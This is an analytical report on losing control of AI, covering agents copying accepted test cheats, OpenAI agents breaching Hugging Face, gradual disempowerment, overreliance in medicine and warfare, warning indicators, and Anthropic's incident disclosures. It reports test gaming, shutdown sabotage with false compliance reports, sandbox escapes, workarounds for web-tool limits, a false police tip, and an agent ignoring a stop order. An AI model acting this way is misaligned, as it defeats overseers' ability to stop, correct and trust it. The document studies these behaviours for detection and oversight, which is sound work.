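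Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it.

| What the agent had seen | Cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% after seeing only honest work |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% | – |
| An accepted cheat, followed by an honest agent's warning | 82% | 20% when the cheat had no label |
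| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 70% | 32% if the earlier record was empty |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbour |

The first comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that led one agent to cheat was likely to lead the others to cheat anyway. The effect was still very large in a cleaner comparison, in which Vaid planted accepted cheats in the record. One planted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

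Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and the cheat shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. The experiments suggest that both matter. Agents copied an identical cheat much more often when it was labeled as accepted, but many copied it even after it had been rejected. If a company catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it, they may still copy it.

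The results vary widely by model and task. After seeing a cheat accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a capable model does not have to cheat. In the networks, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second. Cheating also mostly stopped when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

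A developer that tests agents only one at a time could miss all of this. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting honest agents' warnings to a team before the check accepts a cheat. When the cheat had no "accepted" label, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2.

### How far these events were from an unrecoverable loss

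The harm disclosed so far from each of these events is far below $1.4 billion, the level of damage at which Stix and colleagues start to call an event a loss of control. On their scale, the Hugging Face attack and the British test are both deviations. Vaid's experiments caused no harm outside the laboratory.

The Hugging Face attack fits the category of deviation less well than the other cases do. Deviations are supposed to be fairly easy to contain, but this one lasted for days, affected two companies, and continued inside OpenAI after Hugging Face had ended it on its side. By the UN panel's definition, which requires no minimum level of damage, OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents because it could not reliably constrain them.

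Several things made recovery possible. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI owned, so OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs. Hugging Face could cancel the credentials they were using. Nobody relied on the agents for anything essential, so stopping them did little harm compared with switching off the software that runs a hospital or power grid. An unrecoverable loss would probably require agents that could keep running beyond their operators' reach, or that people could not stop without serious harm.

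Some of these protections were weaker than they sound. By 19 July, the agents had administrator access to a cluster that supported the virtual machines in which OpenAI's agents ran, so they were gaining control over part of the system meant to contain them. In the British test, the last barrier to the malicious code was a maintainer who read it carefully. The agents also had a trivial goal, passing a test, and the damage came from the methods they used to pursue it. Agents with a more ambitious goal might have had reason to resist when people tried to stop them.

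### Negligence or a deeper problem with training?

The UN panel's default reading of the Hugging Face incident is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. Its more serious concern is that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

Plenty of evidence points to negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The people who led the response to the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. OpenAI then restarted a test full of unsolved tasks without the monitoring it used elsewhere. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public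 ChatGPT models could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Other organisations made similar mistakes. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which an evaluation partner's test wrongly connected Claude models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Those four cases fit the negligence reading best, since a model could have attacked a real system while following its instructions as it understood them.

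The legal position is less clear. The security expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to hack Hugging Face. Negligence does not require that intent, so a company could be at fault for poor safeguards without having committed a crime.

Weak security would not explain why the agents tried to break out. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It believes the communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together, and acknowledges that training reinforced the probing. The agents also continued the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. Mythos 5, from a different company, behaved similarly, which makes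 a quirk of one OpenAI model a less likely explanation.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she personally considered the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get. The second claim goes well beyond the evidence from this incident, because it depends on whether future agents would hide similar behaviour until people could no longer stop them. The agents in this attack left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could read them.

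Some critics object to describing AI systems as agents with goals of their own. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that writing about AI as if it acted by itself hides the people who design, train and release it. He was criticising an earlier report from the UN panel and wrote before OpenAI had disclosed its role, but his objection applies here too. "The agents attacked Hugging Face" is true, but it omits that OpenAI chose the rewards, the tasks and the safeguards.

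Still, responsibility and cause are separate questions. If a dog gets out through an open gate and bites someone, the owner is responsible whether or not the dog is unusually aggressive, but the dog's temperament matters for deciding whether a better gate will be enough. Likewise, OpenAI can be fully responsible for the attack and also have a training problem it does not yet know how to fix.

The practical disagreement is over how long better gates will work. If it applied evenly, a hundredfold reduction would cut 700 attacking agents to about seven. That would be a great improvement, but a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's systems. The UN panel also questions whether safeguards designed today will work against agents that can understand and plan around them. However, Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments suggests that better training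 can make a large difference, at least on simple tasks.

Both readings rest largely on what OpenAI has said about itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's call for inquiries into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause. The terms METR and OpenAI agreed for the August investigation excluded both questions and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. A lawsuit could reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records.

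## Gradual loss: formal authority without real influence

People can also lose control gradually, to systems that do as they are told. People usually have a good reason for handing over each decision.

### How delegation wears away control

Breast screening shows how this gradual loss can begin and why it is hard to object to. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers per scan, and their reading workload fell by 44%. A clinic that turned down AI support would find fewer cancers and need more of its radiologists' time.

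The trial ended there, but such a clinic would now need fewer radiologists, and medical students might avoid a specialty that they expect machines to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper discussed below, calls this anticipatory disinvestment. People stop building a human skill because they expect automation, which makes the automation more necessary when it comes.

The remaining staff then have more output to check, and they cannot see some of the faults. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out the overall error rate.

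Refusing good advice can also do harm. In a trial of 50 physicians, the median score on written diagnostic cases was 76% for those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases and no real patients, but a hospital manager could reasonably conclude from such results that doctors should overrule the software less often. Sánchez adds that a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information.

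By this stage a doctor still signs every diagnosis and can refuse any one of them, but the hospital no longer has the time or staff to refuse a large share. The hospital could reverse this, but training new radiologists would take years.

### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people completely. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that didn't need human work and thought.

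In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose wages and the power to strike or boycott.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who ruins the population also ruins the tax base. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Automated police and armed forces would remove another reason.

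Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of the world's media, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues think that repairing one of these systems can weaken another, so they may not keep each other in check. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. That replaces the lost wages, but citizens now rely on the state for their living, and the state no longer depends on their taxes.

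Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces and what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, since growth and public services might both look excellent.

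The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all these roles. If AI only makes human workers more productive, employers and governments still need them. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests strong institutions can survive a government's new source of money. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and governments in this scenario would not.

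Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He argued that because trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure, AI may become much better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. A system rewarded for fewer complaints might learn to suppress them. People would correct the measures for a while, until the corrections became too complicated for them. Christiano assumed that developers had failed to make AI share their intentions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each system did what its developer or owner asked.

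### Would obedient AI prevent it?

If AI systems are obedient and honest, people could ask them for help staying in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, argues that leaders with truthful and extremely capable AI advisers would hear about their coming loss of power in time to stop it. Another proposal is to give every citizen an AI representative to negotiate for them.

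*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply from the paper's side, accepts that representatives would help but doubts they would be enough. Companies and governments would have representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are human and sometimes lose to a cleverer opponent. A cheap model might have no chance against an expensive one. A company's agents would also share a goal, while millions of citizens' agents would first have to agree on one.

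Neither side has much evidence here. The reply admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in intelligence affect bargaining between AI systems. Citizens' agents might also organise more easily than citizens do now, which would offset part of the companies' advantage.

Property and the vote are a second defence against this loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned money for themselves, voters could tax it heavily. On this view, the danger is that a few people end up with far too much power, rather than that everyone loses it. The essay's guess is that total human disempowerment with obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

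The usual reply is that legal power can become separated from influence. Christiano imagined investors who own shares in highly profitable companies but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has made a difference. In an interview published by Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares the process to the history of monarchy, in which kings once had absolute power and their successors are figureheads.

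The British monarchy is good evidence that formal authority can outlast real influence, since much of the government still acts in the king's name. It is weaker evidence that people lose power without noticing, because Charles I and James II knew what was happening and fought it. Parliament's army defeated Charles, who was executed in 1649, and James fled the country in 1688.

This dispute matters less for most people than it seems to, because both sides expect citizens to lose influence once nobody needs their work. They disagree about whether owners and senior officials would lose it too.

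A third objection is that societies adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the movements, conflicts and changes of mind that new technologies have often provoked. The scenarios therefore show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand it, so they can respond better later than they could now.

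Kulveit and colleagues answer that people who resist will lose out to competitors who don't. Christiano likewise expected that some states would slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička's criticism is partly fair, because a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete, but it does not show that the opposition would win. California did restrict Waymo's cars within days, but it had video of the incidents and one company to hold responsible, and people losing influence over many years might have neither.

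The critics also ask whether handing over decisions to an AI would be bad, since people can be selfish and short-sighted and a trustworthy AI might govern better. Someone who cares only about living standards could accept handing them over. But people would have to be right about the AI's trustworthiness before they gave up the means of correcting it.

### Do people rely too much on AI, and do they lose skills?

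The available evidence is about individuals, mostly doctors. It is fairly strong on one point, that people often accept wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

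The experimenters had invented the AI and made it wrong far more often than real products are, so the study provides little evidence about error rates in hospitals. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert. Physicians therefore defer to people as well as machines, although one AI product can give the same wrong advice in thousands of hospitals at once. Training may not fully solve the problem. In a trial of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately flawed suggestions still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

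The evidence that people lose skills is weaker. The decline in tumour detection mentioned earlier comes from a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, did not find the same decline.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison** | Examinations without AI in the three months before and after clinics introduced it | Examinations before doctors used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed |
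| **Doctors** | 19 experienced | 6 experienced and 7 inexperienced |
| **Examinations** | 1,443 | 5,013 |
| **What counted as a detection** | At least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| **Detection without AI, before and after** | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |

The Polish decline is six percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published criticisms: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

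Skill loss in colonoscopy is plausible but unproven. Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after losing access to the AI. The experienced doctors had not detected more with AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Randomised experiments have found effects within minutes, on much simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some of them use an AI assistant, and then took it away without warning. In their better-controlled experiment, which analysed 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion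 rules probably left more weak participants in the AI group.

People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so part of that difference may come from the kind of person who asks for answers. A session of about 15 minutes, with no penalty for mistakes, also cannot show that anyone permanently lost a skill. The results may only show that people who skip the practice do worse on the test.

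A study by Shen and Tamkin bears more directly on control. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises it as finding that novice programmers with AI assistance were worse at reading code, finding faults in it and understanding the ideas behind it, which are the skills someone would need to check an AI's code. The study had only 52 participants.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might adopt false beliefs or hand over decisions that depend on their own values. Some users asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the reply word for word. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

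In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, do not know what caused the rise, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. If the ratings reflect what users want, a company competing for users has a reason to build assistants that take over more of users' decisions.

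Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as a loss of power. A sailor with GPS gives up very little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars, but a radiologist who can no longer tell when the software is wrong has lost the ability that made their approval of its readings worthwhile.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a contested case of people formally approving what software helps produce. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

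The average is not the time anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people can review targets at once. The number of teams needed is

teams at work = targets per hour × hours spent on each target

A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour. Working around the clock, 42 teams could keep up if each review took an hour, and seven could if each took ten minutes. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war began. The figure is therefore compatible with careful review and with hardly any, but no single commander could have examined every target properly.

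One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

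These statements could all be true. Software can work as designed and still point to a school because its information is old. A person can make the final decision without the time or evidence to make a different one. Amodei's answer also suggests that the company supplying a model may be unable to say how its customer used it.

Of the reported causes, over-reliance on AI would come closest to a gradual loss of control, especially if reviewers approved nearly everything the system proposed. Outdated intelligence could have led to the same strike without any AI. If officers ignored warnings, somebody had seen the problem but could not stop the strike. Investigators would need to know what the reviewers of this target saw, how long they had to review it, and how often they rejected other targets. Without those records, the strike is not good evidence that commanders had lost control of their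 targeting.

### The state of vulnerability

Heavy dependence on AI can also make an abrupt loss more likely. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for when AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction.

Suppose a country's power grid, ports and hospitals all use agents built on the same model, and a faulty update makes every agent misread its instructions. The agents have no hostile goal, and operators could switch them off. But most of the people who knew how to run these systems by hand have retired. Replacing those workers would take months, and hospitals can manage for only days without reliable power.

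Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a related risk, "critical overreliance", one of its four priority areas for research on society's resilience. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* gives energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications as examples. Christiano expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, when many automated systems would face unfamiliar conditions at once and one failure could set off others.

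Stix and colleagues think society will very likely face a loss-of-control threat at some point. Competition pushes companies and governments to give AI wider access, and even if researchers solved alignment, malfunctions would still sometimes happen. If the chance of a serious enough failure were only 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and it would approach 100% over longer periods.

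That conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying roughly constant. If people learned from small failures and halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Aviation became much safer this way, but people had many separate accidents to learn from. A failure that hit every system at once might leave people unable to apply the lesson.

Stix and colleagues recommend holding the vulnerability in "perennial suspension", which means preventing a catalyst from turning it into a loss of control for as long as it lasts. They suggest rules on where AI may be used, emergency plans that are easy to carry out, and tests and monitoring suited to each setting. A society could also keep enough trained people to do the work without AI, but that would be expensive. A screening clinic that kept enough radiologists to read every scan unaided would give up much of the saving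 it had adopted AI to achieve.

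## Observable signs of retained and of lost control

People who want to know whether they are losing control of an autonomous system have to decide which signs to look for and make sure someone is watching for them. Intelligence agencies do this with a method called indications and warning, which American analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups.

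### Indicators and indications

An indicator is a development that analysts define in advance as a sign that an event they fear may be coming. An indication is documented evidence that an indicator has occurred. For the company with the payments agent, one indicator might be that the agent contacts a computer outside an approved list. A firewall record of such a contact would be an indication. The company can use its indicators to decide which records to keep, and an indication can trigger a planned response.

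Writing the list first also helps separate teams notice the same signs. If a shared list had included unauthorised communication between agents, the OpenAI staff who handled the July outage would have had a reason to look for the message board that another team had seen in May.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) applied the method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They developed their indicators through interviews, two tabletop exercises, and four closed meetings with AI companies, academics and policy experts.

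The method is weaker here than it was in the Cold War. An army preparing to attack has to move troops and fuel, and analysts can study how earlier wars began. Nobody has records of a severe loss of control over AI, so analysts cannot check the list against a past case. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that future systems might cause a loss of control in a way nobody foresaw.

### Seven signs in a system's behaviour

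The first indicator is scheming, in which a system secretly pursues a goal its operators do not share while appearing to cooperate. An observer might see it behave well in tests and differently in real use, or give reasons that do not match its actions. To check, the observer can compare the reasoning the system writes as it works with a separate log of what it did. Records from tests alone can be misleading. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised that they were being tested.

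Deception, the systematic creation of false beliefs in people, can be detected when an agent's reports don't match other records. The coding agent that wiped a company's database also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored. Anyone who read only the agent's messages would have believed it, but the database's logs and backups would have shown that the messages were false. Such logs have to be stored where the agent cannot alter them, because agents in Anthropic's case studies altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

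A manipulative system finds people who are easy to influence and treats them differently from everyone else. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to target vulnerable users and behave appropriately with the rest, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. At that rate, a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and the system's average score would look excellent. To find the problem, the reviewer would have to sort the logs by type of user and compare the groups.

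Self-preservation means avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a task in a sealed environment that was due to shut down before they finished. In the initial trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it for some models. The evidence is in the script's edit history and the computer's record of what was still running. The models' explanations are less reliable, since some reported compliance while describing how the model had prevented the shutdown. The sabotage may have been only a means of finishing the task, but an operator trying to stop the models would have had the same difficulty.

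Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest of the seven indicators to detect with ordinary security tools. The signs include unusual requests to other software, unexpected network connections, requests for more permissions, and data leaving the system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven have already appeared, but they do not assign any of their 11 groups of examples to this indicator. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since provided a clear example.

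Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Researchers trained an agent to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which had always earned the same reward as reaching the coin. Evaluators can look for this problem by comparing a system's results in training with its results in unfamiliar settings.

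Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. This is a weak example, because people write insecure code too. To show that a model had learned the wrong goal and didn't just lack skill, an investigator would need evidence that it could have written secure code.

The last indicator is drift, a gradual decline in a system's truthfulness or compliance with safety rules. Detecting it requires repeating the same tests for months and logging every change to the model. Without the log, nobody could tell whether the developer's own update had caused the decline. An unlogged change to the model would be more worrying, because the system might be modifying itself.

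### Why behaviour is only part of the evidence

All seven indicators concern what the system does. The welfare office from earlier, where an official signs every decision but can no longer refuse one, might show none of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise this gradual loss, which they describe as losing control to AI rather than losing control of it, but their indicators are much better suited to abrupt loss.

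A system can also show several of the signs while people remain fully in control. When o3 sabotaged its shutdown script, it was in a sealed environment that the researchers could still switch off. Good behaviour does not prove that people are in control, either. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a model stopped attacking a real organisation once it identified that the target was not part of a test. This is encouraging evidence about the model, but it does not show human control, because no person stopped the attack.

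Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. They found that as agents prove useful, operators read the agents' work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Detecting this requires watching how people respond to the agent.

### Signs in people and institutions

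The most direct sign is whether an order to stop takes effect. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, and the operator believes that the operation has stopped. But another agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps changing shipments through a separate service.

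A useful stop test would withdraw permission halfway through a task and count the actions that still take place after the deadline for stopping. The count should come from the systems that carry out the actions, such as the shipping software, and not from the agent or its control screen. The test should also cover every delegated process. If 100 processes each had an independent 99% chance of stopping in time, the chance that all 100 would do so would be only about 37%.

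The slowest stopping time matters more than the average. Suppose 99 processes stop within a second and one takes ten minutes. The average is about seven seconds, well within a one-minute deadline, but one process has missed that deadline by nine minutes.

An agent might also ignore an order for reasons that many people would admire. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm and kept doing so after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The researchers constructed the scenario, so it is poor evidence of how often this would happen. But it shows that a stop test measures control rather than good judgement, because an executive who can stop an agent only when it agrees does not control it.

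Detection time, the gap between an event and someone noticing it, is another sign. An organisation should measure it separately from response time, because a quick response is of little use if it begins months late. It can test whether it could reverse the damage by restoring a system from backup and recording how long that takes and how much is lost. Testers should not rely on the AI's opinion of whether recovery is possible, given what the coding agent told its user about the database.

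Dependence is harder to see because everything may be working well. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise essential work without the AI. For example, a hospital could switch off its scheduling software for a day and count the mistakes and delayed appointments. If managers announced the drill weeks ahead and brought in extra staff, the hospital would look less dependent than it is.

Managers can also look at how often people overrule the system. A low rate is ambiguous, because the advice might be excellent or nobody might be checking it. If auditors know how often the advice is wrong, though, they can work out a limit:

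share of errors caught ≤ share of advice overruled ÷ share of advice that is wrong

If 5% of the advice is wrong and staff overrule 1% of all the advice, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, and fewer if some of the advice they overrule is right. An organisation could also plant a few known errors and see how often people notice them, as the mammogram experiment did, as long as it removes them before they harm anyone.

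Outsiders need to be able to check these signs, because an organisation that measures its own control has a reason to overstate it. The organisation may also lack evidence. Eurasia Review suggests that when records are missing or unreliable, the organisation should describe control as unverified and reduce the system's permissions. This is sensible for weapons or power stations. In an ordinary office, where records often have gaps, it could mean restricting useful software every week, so the size of the reduction should depend on how much harm the system could do.

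### How Anthropic found what its models had done

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways that Anthropic did not intend. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. The cases are useful for studying detection because outsiders can reconstruct part of the timeline. Anthropic sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a limit in a web tool.

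Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three incidents. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, it went to the real site and submitted the real form. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of another form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and used it to finish a calculation.

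*Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. A company that wanted to find such cases would look for tasks that succeeded after a route was blocked, because checking only for success would miss the problem.

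The case that attracted the most attention was a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness who remembered seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

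It is unclear which of the seven indicators this incident fits. The tip was false and could have misled detectives, so it resembles deception. But Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing that Claude seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The police objected that an AI system had presented invented information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic was describing the model's purpose and the police were describing the likely effect on a reader.

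Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They first learned of the tip from Anthropic, then found it in their own records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators. The spam label prevented any harm, but officials did not explain why the tip was marked as spam, so there is little reason to expect that another one would be stopped the same way.

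Other incidents had taken longer to discover, including the four intrusions that followed a partner's misconfigured tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and disclosed three of the four intrusions a week later.

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unauthorised access by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6** | January | August | About seven months |
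| **Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July** | April | Late July | About three months |
| **False police tip** | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

The affected organisations were not a dependable backup for detecting intrusions. Two of the three in the July disclosure had not noticed them, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). AISI had caught its own agents within about three days from unusual network traffic, whereas Anthropic found its cases by reading old transcripts.

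Hundreds of millions of transcripts are hard to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the January incident, while gathering material to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This search flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

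That result is only partly reassuring. A search that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, which might share its blind spots. The police tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published the result. Anthropic considers the tip much less severe, so it doesn't contradict the result, but it shows that a search for one kind of event can miss others.

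Anthropic has since added an automatic classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works, detection takes seconds instead of months. But the model that sent the police tip was supposed to be using the web, so a classifier that looks only for escapes might have let the tip through.

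Anthropic updated other tools for web use, and in tests they blocked every reported case, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. As with the transcript search, success on known cases is weak evidence that the tools would catch unknown ones. Anthropic also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. This protects against cases the tools would miss but makes the evaluations less realistic.

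Almost everything known about these events comes from Anthropic, which chose to look for them and to publish what it found. An AI expert cited by Reuters suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that nobody has detected or disclosed, according to Mint. A company that reports many incidents may be looking harder than one that reports none.

### Who is watching from outside

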